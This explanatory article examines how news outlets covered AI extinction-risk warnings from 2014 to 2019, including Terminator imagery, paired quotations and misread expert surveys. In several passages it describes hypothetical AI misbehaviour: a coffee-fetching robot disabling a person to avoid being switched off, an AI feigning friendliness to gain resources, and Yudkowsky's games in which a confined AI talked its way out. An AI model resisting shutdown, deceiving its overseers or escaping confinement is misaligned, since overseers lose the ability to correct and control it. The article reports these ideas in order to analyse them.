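# Terminator pictures, paired quotations and robot headlines in AI risk journalism, 2014–2019

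## What were the AI warnings of 2014–2019, and how did newsrooms handle them?

Between 2014 and 2019, warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe became regular news. They came from a physicist, a philosopher, several technology billionaires and some AI researchers. The warnings were about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of them concerned superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

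Three habits of the press drew complaints. Picture editors illustrated articles about AI risk with the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film and its sequels. Reporters paired a warner, who said that advanced AI could be catastrophic, with a dismisser, who said that this worry was mistaken, remote or harmful. Headline writers presented a fear about badly specified goals as a fear of hostile robots. Whether the complaints were fair depends first on what the warners were arguing.

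### A goal with something left out

*Of myths and moonshine* (2014) states the argument briefly and well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, wrote it as a comment on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate one another. He was concerned about a machine that makes very good decisions, not one that wakes up and turns evil. By "good" he meant only that the outcomes score well on a goal that a designer has written down.

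The written goal may not match what people value, because nobody knows how to specify human values exactly. This problem is now called misalignment, which means that a system competently pursues a goal that differs from what its makers wanted. A system can be misaligned without malice or consciousness. A second problem is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to acquire computing power and other resources, since it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off.

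Russell explained the reason in terms of optimisation. Suppose a system controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often set the other variables to extreme values, because the best-scoring plan does so whenever it improves the *k* variables even slightly. People may care a great deal about one of those other variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and family.

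A modern version appears in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Danny Fortson quoted it when he interviewed Russell for the Times of London. People ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer. Within hours it reads the whole biomedical literature and proposes millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it induces tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The time to a cure is one of the *k* variables, and the health of people who do not yet have cancer is one of the variables left out. A score that counts only time ranks a trial on all of humanity above a slower trial on existing patients, however much harm the faster trial does.

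The designer could add a rule against giving people tumours, but would also have to foresee every other omission. In Russell's next example, the machine reverses ocean acidification with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

None of this proves that a catastrophe will happen, and Russell did not say it did. He held that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility of catastrophe was enough to act on, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He answered those who put the danger centuries away by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as moonshine in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows that confident denials can quickly prove wrong, but it gives no reason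 to expect the same of denials about AI.

Russell was answering a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagined cheap assassination drones and argued that it didn't matter whether terrorists or an algorithm directed them, because the harm comes from the drone. He added that no algorithm of the day was good enough to run such a campaign, and that talk of AI taking over distracted people from the political problem of controlling the hardware. Russell put more weight on the quality of the decisions. He argued that a sufficiently capable decision-maker with an internet connection would already have access to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure, so he took little comfort from the absence of killer drones. Their underlying disagreement was about how capable such systems could become, and how soon.

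### Who said what, and when

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race".

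The Edge debate took place in November, between those last two remarks, and it began with press coverage. Edge's editor, John Brockman, recalled in an introduction to the talk that Lanier had arrived with news reports about Musk and Hawking on his mind, and cited a CNBC article from that June. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that had worked on the problem for years, answered the sceptics within days in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). MIRI noted that Musk's and Hawking's remarks seemed to draw heavily on Bostrom, and complained that some participants were rebutting arguments Bostrom had not made, probably because they had not had time to read him. MIRI had a stake in the quarrel, but Russell made much the same complaint. So some of the sceptics in 2014 were already replying to a version of the argument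 that had passed through a celebrity's remark and a news report.

An open letter on research priorities for AI appeared in January 2015. At the end of that month, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not.

The best-known clash came in July 2017, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible" in a live broadcast. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The two names soon became shorthand for the dispute. PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Liberal Democrat spokesperson in the House of Lords ahead of a parliamentary debate, opened by asking whether AI was a force for good or evil and presented Musk's and Zuckerberg's views as the two answers.

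Russell's *Human Compatible* appeared in October 2019, and that month he also made his case in the New York Times. The blog post *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the problem was not Hollywood's humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate people, a distinction he had been drawing for five years.

Russell was the only person in this chronology who had made a career of AI research. Musk, Hawking, Gates and Zuckerberg were famous, and newsrooms chose which warnings to cover largely by the speaker's fame. An editor could get a date, a short quotation and a name readers knew from a remark by Hawking, but none of these from a long book of philosophy.

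### Who makes the picture and the headline

Different people make the different parts of a news article, which matters when assigning blame. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that a separate newsroom department handles visual work and that journalists seldom help choose the final photograph. Whoever chooses it is usually on deadline and turns to a stock library, a commercial collection of ready-made images.

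Those libraries' pictures of AI are mostly robots, glowing brains and blue code. *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), a guide that came out of workshops and roundtables with more than 100 participants, lists the Terminator among the images that have dominated public communication about AI. Both accounts date from after 2019, though Mustaklem says that AI pictures from ten or even twenty-five years earlier look much the same.

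Picture editors have a practical excuse, because software has no appearance and they have to put something at the top of the page. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues make this point about invisible technologies in general. They also found that people, not robots, were the dominant subject in German press pictures of AI, so stock libraries are an uncertain guide to what newspapers printed.

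Editors write newspaper headlines, and reporters rarely see them before publication. Craig Silverman wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review around 2009 that every print journalist will say "I don't write the headlines" at least once. HeraldNet's *A few words about headline writing* explains that nobody can write a headline until an editor has laid out the page and knows how much room there is, and by then most reporters have gone home. The headline can end up claiming more than the article does. Silverman's examples include an Australian newspaper whose headline said a politician approved of bank bonuses, when in the article he had only questioned whether the G20 should regulate pay.

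The separation between reporting and headline writing was weakening by the time of the AI warnings. A staff writer at the Connecticut newspaper The Day explains in *Is this a good headline?* that reporters there now suggest headlines for online stories, and the editor who posts the story often leaves them unchanged. At the American broadcaster NPR, reporters and editors work on headlines together (NPR, 2025). Readers therefore cannot tell from the page whether a copy editor or the reporter wrote a misleading headline from 2014 or 2017.

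Speed also affects sourcing. A science reporter may cover nanotechnology one week and stem cells the next, and has no time to work through Bostrom before filing. It is quicker to reuse a quotation already in circulation and call someone who will disagree with it. Competition for online readers added another pressure. In 2018 Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained of an "AI misinformation epidemic", meaning stories that misrepresent research to collect retweets and clicks. He based this on his own frustration and that of colleagues, not on a count of articles. John Naughton's blog post *The unhinged discourse around AI* quotes the Guardian article in which Lipton made the complaint. The Next Web's *The future of AI journalism is less hyperbole and smarter readers* (2020) traces that article to the 2017 excitement over two negotiating chatbots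 at Facebook.

### Balance, and the climate precedent

Reporters quoted two sides of a dispute long before the AI warnings of 2014–2019, and they do it on principle. Under the usual definition of balance, they present the views of legitimate spokespeople for each side and give both roughly equal attention. Sharon Dunwoody, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explained the appeal in 2005 in Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. Most journalists have neither the time nor the training to judge which of two scientists is right, but they can at least report each claim accurately and include all the competing claims. Dunwoody thought both norms deserved respect, but she worried that readers conclude from a balanced story that no one knows what is true.

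False balance means presenting two sides as more evenly matched than the evidence or the spread of expert opinion supports. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), a study of climate reporting, did much to spread the charge. Boykoff and Boykoff searched the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal for news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002. They sampled every sixth article, 636 in all, and left out editorials and letters.

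Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was warming the planet. Of the 340, 52.65% were coded as balanced, meaning that they gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuation explained all the warming. Another 35.29% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which came closest to what climate scientists thought. In 1988 and 1989 most coverage followed the scientists. Balanced coverage took hold around 1990, as the issue became political and a small group of sceptics began to appear in the news.

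The authors also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming and found 78.20% of them balanced between cautious and urgent action. That figure is higher but is weaker evidence of false balance. Scientists can establish what is heating the atmosphere, but how fast a country should cut emissions, and whether by law or by voluntary schemes, is partly a political question. Even critics of false balance accept that both sides of a political question should be heard.

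People went on citing the 2004 figures as though they described current newspapers. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, checked. They coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. After they had set aside 2,194 that took no discernible view of the causes of climate change, 2,662 remained:

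| Coding | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity a significant cause (accurate) | 2,397 | 90.0% |
| Human and natural causes given equal standing (false balance) | 150 | 5.6% |
| Human contribution denied or negligible | 113 | 4.2% |
| Human activity the only cause | 2 | 0.1% |

The two studies are hard to compare directly because the later one covers more countries and includes letters and editorials. But the New York Times and Washington Post appear in both, and in the later sample only 6.9% and 3.9% of their articles, respectively, were falsely balanced. Accuracy varied more by newspaper than by year. It was 70.8% at Canada's conservative National Post and 97.4% at the Toronto Star. So by the years of the AI warnings, false balance had become uncommon in climate coverage, which had made the term familiar. Anyone who accuses AI reporters of false balance therefore needs evidence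 from AI articles and can no longer rely on the climate precedent.

Dunwoody's alternative was weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter still quotes both sides but also finds out and reports where most experts stand. Her example was a *Science* article about whether warming could shut down the Atlantic current that helps keep Europe mild. It quoted scientists who still feared a collapse, but made clear that most experts on the subject expected a slowdown at worst. In *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism*, Dunwoody (2014) was still urging reporters to use the method in July 2014, just as the AI warnings began.

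Both the accusation and the remedy require a measure of expert opinion. Climate reporters had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assessed the science every few years, and studies finding that 97% of the relevant experts agreed that humans were causing climate change. Reporters covering AI had no such panel, and only a few surveys of what researchers thought about a machine that nobody had built.

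## What did AI researchers think about the risk?

AI researchers disagreed about the risk decades before the 2014–2019 coverage. In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, as Müller and Bostrom recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

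Three newer polls matter most for judging the coverage of 2014–2019. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers about harm, as did AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, asked only about dates, but his poll ran under a headline about whether experts saw a threat.

### Four groups of experts, one average

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, ran their poll in 2012 and 2013, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. A short version of the results came out in 2014. They asked about human-level machine intelligence, the survey term for AI that can do most or all human jobs about as well as people. The exact definition varies between surveys, and theirs specified "most human professions". Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist one day, then divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes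 for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

The questions went to four groups, whose answers differed a good deal:

| Group | Replies | Existential catastrophe (mean probability) | Bad or extremely bad (mean probability) | Even chance of human-level machine intelligence (median year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 35% | 2048 |
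| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 36% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 19% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 21% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% | 31% | 2040 |

Replies from 72 people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, the branch of AI that aims to build human-level machines, did much to raise the pooled figure for catastrophe to 18%. The researchers who ran the survey had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied two-thirds of the replies, so those respondents knew who was asking. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly did technical work, averaged about 7%. A reporter who wanted the view of mainstream researchers should have used that lower figure and added that it came from 55 people.

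People who thought the subject silly may also have declined to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than respondents did, but Müller and Bostrom conceded that the sample was too small to be conclusive.

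### How 18% became "1 in 5 experts"

Müller and Bostrom state under their table that the percentages are means, so the figures alone do not show how many researchers expected a catastrophe. If 100 researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, the mean is 18%, but none of them expects one. The mean would also be 18% if 18 of them were certain of a catastrophe and the other 82 gave it no chance.

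The 2015 article *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'* on Naked Security, a blog run by the security company Sophos, mistook a probability of 18% for a share of experts. It opened by claiming that about 18% of experts believed AI would one day threaten humanity's existence. It gave the number surveyed as 550, which is roughly how many people received the questionnaire. The writer then tried to allow for the people who had not answered, arguing that even if all of them would have chosen a good outcome, one prominent researcher in twenty still expected "the end of days". The writer got this figure by taking 18% of the 31% who replied, which is about 5.6%.

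The website That's Nonsense picked up the Sophos article on the day it appeared and exaggerated its claim in the headline *18% of experts claim AI will likely lead to end of humanity*. The text below the headline said only that these experts believed AI would "possibly" do so. The 18% was originally an average probability, not a share of experts.

This misreading wrongly implies that a fifth of the field expects doom. It also leaves out the researchers who gave catastrophe a 5% or 10% chance, who may have made up far more than a fifth of the field.

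Luke Muehlhauser had reported the survey correctly months earlier. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published by the World Economic Forum, he wrote that top-cited AI scientists assigned an average probability of 8% to existential catastrophe and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance. Muehlhauser ran MIRI and warned about the risk himself, yet he used the top-cited group's figure instead of the more alarming pooled one. He did not mention that only 29 of the 100 scientists in that group had replied.

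### Etzioni's poll and the dispute in MIT Technology Review

Etzioni doubted that Bostrom's respondents were typical. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which it defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. No fellow chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

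Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added up the last two answers to get 92.5% and called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the subtitle, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. They were right, because a person who expects superintelligence in 2060 may be calm or alarmed about it, and the poll gave no way to tell. Russell had taken part and had chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early. Etzioni's reasoning would therefore imply that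 Russell and Bostrom, two of the best-known people warning about AI, saw no danger. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also quoted a passage in which Bostrom said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

Dafoe and Russell had more trouble with a statistic of their own. They wrote that Bostrom had asked about harm, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. This can't be confirmed from Müller and Bostrom's paper, which gives only means. The mean for that group was 21%, which is what it would be if six of the 29 were certain of a bad outcome and the rest answered zero. Dafoe and Russell may have used the raw data, which Müller and Bostrom put online, so their claim could well be correct. But "more than half" could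 mean as few as 15 people, and the figure combines bad outcomes with existential catastrophe.

Etzioni had a fair point about sampling. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, noted that specialists in artificial general intelligence were Müller and Bostrom's largest group, the most likely to reply and the earliest in their predictions. Walsh asked 200 authors from two general AI conferences Müller and Bostrom's question about dates. Their median year for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2061, two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Readers of the news site The Conversation, most of them not experts, gave 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's pooled experts.

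Dafoe and Russell held that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's. Walsh thought the two sets of answers looked similar if Etzioni's superintelligence meant the same as a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, but he found the question too ambiguous and its four possible answers too coarse for firm conclusions.

Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with his critics that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and said his article had offered some. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer the main charge against him, that a question about dates could not measure beliefs about danger.

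Etzioni's own view was milder than the headline. In an interview for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but denied that it was urgent. Muehlhauser also expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but he wanted work to start at once because he thought making them safe would take several decades. The two men disagreed more about how long the preparations would take than about when the machines would arrive, and none of the polls covered preparation time.

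MIT Technology Review seems to have reconsidered the wording, since AI Impacts lists the same article as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", but this title still makes a claim about threat. Other outlets repeated the inference. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* answered its headline with "Not much", above a caption about Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. Nature World News (2016) began with the threat of a robot uprising and attributed the poll to scientists who doubted that AI would do harm. Press coverage had overstated the alarm measured by Müller and Bostrom's survey. It had also presented Etzioni's survey as evidence that researchers were not alarmed, which the survey had not measured.

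### What machine-learning authors said in 2016

The best evidence from the period is AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Katja Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, or about 21%. Their definition of human-level machine intelligence was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again assumed such machines would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%.

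The team also showed respondents the core of Russell's 2014 Edge comment. Two-thirds thought the problem it described was at least moderately important, but only a third thought that working on it now was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI. Nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 11% wanted it lower. The team's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and policy work on spreading the benefits of AI, so this result is weak evidence that respondents feared extinction. Overall, the typical respondent accepted Russell's argument and saw a small but real chance of catastrophe, but did not think the problem should come first.

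Grace and her colleagues asked some participants how far public concern about AI came from misunderstandings, and 74 described the misunderstandings they thought most important. Thirteen of them said people underestimated how far off general AI was, seven blamed fiction, six mentioned the belief that AI would be human-like or sentient, and five blamed poor reporting. Because respondents answered in their own words, the low count for reporting suggests that researchers thought of other complaints first, but it doesn't show that they found no fault with the press.

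Lubin covered the survey for the online magazine Inverse under the headline *There's a 5% Chance A.I. Leads to Extinction-Level Disaster*. The headline presented the median opinion of 352 people as a fact about the future and left out the assumption that human-level machines will exist. Lubin also reported that researchers "on average" gave the five outcomes 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These figures were medians, which is why they could add up to only 80%. When each person's answers total 100%, the means must also total 100%, but the medians need not.

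Careful readers also misreported the survey. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 post, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Grace's team had surveyed 1,634 experts, "5% of whom" predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. He mistook a median probability for a share of respondents, and the number of people invited for the number who replied. Alexander took AI risk seriously and had no obvious reason to play the result down, so misreporting the survey does not by itself show that a writer wanted to mislead.

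### From 2019 to 2026

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed authors from six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the survey as the largest of its kind. About 15% of those contacted took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025. The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One covered any future AI advances, another only a human failure to control AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

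Honest summaries of those answers can leave very different impressions. For the question about any AI advances, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was pulled up by a minority of high answers. Campaigners often give the share of respondents at or above a threshold. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence. Its website, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, cites the finding that 48% of respondents in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The figure for 2023 was 38%, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses to support the claim of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat. But 62% gave a chance below 10%, so the claim holds only if many of those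 smaller chances also count as significant.

News reports still blurred the difference between a probability and a share of people. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* stated that nearly 58% of researchers agreed AI could trigger catastrophic consequences. It gave no threshold, and even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would agree that it could happen. Pollsters have also confused the two. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of an expert panel, in November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that had given a probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened, and their average prediction was 23%.

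Hundreds of scientists and other public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

Bengio publicly changed his mind. In 2019 he was still saying that superintelligence was far off, but in 2023 he signed the statement and put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. In October 2026 he published an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", addressed to staff at the firms building the most advanced systems. A journalist who quoted him in 2019 saying that superintelligence was far off reported his view fairly, even though he later became alarmed.

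The surveys show no such turn among researchers as a whole. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. Following the field through its most famous members would have given the impression of a much larger shift.

By autumn 2026 employees of the leading companies were giving much higher numbers. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collected several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments did not regulate and companies did not slow down together. All three volunteered their views, and other well-known researchers are far less worried. Yann LeCun, for example, has put the risk at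 effectively zero.

No survey on the scale of the 2023 one has replaced it. AI Impacts polled researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace said the results were still to come. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts which AI risks deserve priority, not how likely extinction is. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported 241 language models' answers to the extinction question and compared them with the human answers from 2023.

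### Who answers, and how well they forecast

The answer can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the audience's answers to almost the same extinction question at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers of 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, but two years had also passed and the wording differed slightly, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap. Public statements are selected too. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, roughly compared surveys with published predictions by similar people and found that the published predictions put human-level AI up to 23 years earlier. People who expect little to happen for a long time seldom write books saying so. Likewise, a list of worried professors,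 such as Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, shows that they exist but doesn't show how common they are.

Several researchers accused the 2023 survey of a similar bias. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined to answer them, because many were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, and objected that the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, and suspected that busy senior people were more likely to do the same. The magazine overstated its evidence in the headline, since it wrote in the subtitle only that the survey "may have been biased".

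Grace has a good answer to part of this. Her invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Her most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to raise an alarm, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. None of this shows what the 85% who did not respond would have said. Grace also concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction, because the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

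The wording of a question affects the answers at least as much. In 2016 Grace's team asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and the median respondent expected a 50% chance of such machines within 40 years. Others were asked first about particular jobs and then about the automation of all jobs, and gave 90 years, although machines that can do every task can also do every job. Estimates of catastrophe may depend just as much on how the question is asked. Grace cites an experiment in which people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than others did. She doubts that the result would hold up widely, because only one study had found it.

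A reporter can describe researchers' beliefs accurately even if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. The researchers' forecasting record gives little reason to trust their exact numbers. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able, within 50 years, to routinely produce and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on open mathematical problems. People had supplied the problems, so the model had not met every part of the 2016 description, but AI had clearly advanced faster than forecast.

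Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* describes a project in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and trained forecasters put it below 1%. The forecasters had practice with probabilities and the AI experts knew the technology, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction that could show which group to believe.

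## Why did people on both sides object to the Terminator picture?

The usual picture is a still of the films' robot, either as a metal skeleton with red eyes or as Arnold Schwarzenegger, who plays a version covered in skin. Before reading the article, readers gather from the picture that the danger is an armed robot that means harm. Most also recognise the film, and may conclude that people who fear AI got the idea from films.

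A misaligned AI would not need a body, since it could act through people from a distant server. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described how in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris that MIRI transcribed in February 2018. He argued that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to pretend to be friendly, because people give more resources to a machine they trust. Yudkowsky had also played a confined AI in two games, and by his account he persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him both times, using only text chat. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he did it, and a game played for $10 or $20 is weak evidence of what would happen in a real laboratory.

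The danger does not depend on a weapon either. In Russell's cancer example, people die from medical trials. Harris allowed that some chain of events could end with armies of malicious robots attacking people, but said the concern was not that machines would turn malicious on their own.

The most misleading part of the Terminator picture is the robot's ill will. The Next Web (2019) reported an exchange in which Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If nothing else can go wrong, pressing the button removes the only risk of failure. The robot's best plan therefore includes pressing it, however small the chance that the person would switch it off. Russell stressed that the robot had no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct.

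Terminator pictures also make the people warning about AI look as if they got their ideas from a film, though Russell based his argument on the mathematics of optimisation.

### A serious risk made to look silly

When Fortson visited Russell at home in Berkeley in 2019, Russell said he would not give an interview until Fortson agreed "not to put a Terminator on it". He complained that the media were very fond of putting one on anything to do with AI.

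Fortson found the request a little ironic. In 2017 Russell had released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. In it, swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress and explode in their faces. The drones have a physical body and a weapon, the same features Russell objected to in the Terminator picture. But the film was about machines that people deliberately send to kill, which Russell thought were already possible. Misalignment concerns machines that nobody meant to be dangerous, so an armed robot illustrates it poorly, even though it suits *Slaughterbots*. Readers who knew Russell from the film could easily have confused the two dangers.

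At the end of the article, Fortson admitted that Russell would not be happy with the newspaper, which had recently illustrated a review of his book with a Terminator robot. Russell could get a promise from the reporter he was talking to, but he had no control over whoever illustrated the books pages.

In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky told Harris that "all of us on all sides of this issue are annoyed" with journalists who insisted on putting a Terminator on every article about the subject. Harris had just called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear" and a straw man that they often ran into. Yudkowsky added that nobody sensible on his side thought computer chips would break the laws of physics and start wanting to hurt people.

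Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had described how the film version makes it harder for AI researchers to take machine deception seriously. They know how much work it takes to make a program generate pictures of birds, so they assume that a deceptive machine would take just as much deliberate work, and they dismiss the idea as a Hollywood plot. Yudkowsky was worried about a general system that learns how people behave and works out for itself that deceiving them is useful.

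Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who covered AI risk, said on a podcast in March 2021 that science fiction about robots that deeply loathe humanity had harmed work on AI risk. She thought these stories made the whole subject seem ridiculous to anyone who had them in mind. The pseudonymous blogger skluug later quoted her remarks.

### A distant risk made to look near

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and thought the risk was remote, also disliked the Terminator picture. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reported his remarks from an interview with The Verge in October 2017. LeCun recalled that "100 percent" of press articles on AI had once carried a Terminator, and he was glad to see fewer. He said that AI posed real dangers but none in the immediate or even medium term, and that machines were "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence.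 The A.V. Club, an entertainment site, joked that it would keep using the pictures.

Others worried about the effect on the field. Silicon Republic's *AI expert* (2016) reported a plea to stop talking about Skynet and the Terminator, on the grounds that an aura of fear could keep AI from reaching its potential.

Sceptics also used the film's name. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. This is a good reply to the picture's suggestion of ill will, but it does not address Russell's coffee example, in which the robot disables a person without any such instinct.

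The fullest collection of sceptical complaints appeared in October 2019, the week *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened. BBC News' *Why Terminator* compared the films' effect to *Jaws*, which gave many people a false idea of sharks. Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". Yoshua Bengio, who four years later became prominent for warning about AI risk, thought the films did not fit how researchers build AI systems, and said the best systems of the day could not control even a mouse's body. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, preferred to call much of what passes for AI "computers and statistics".

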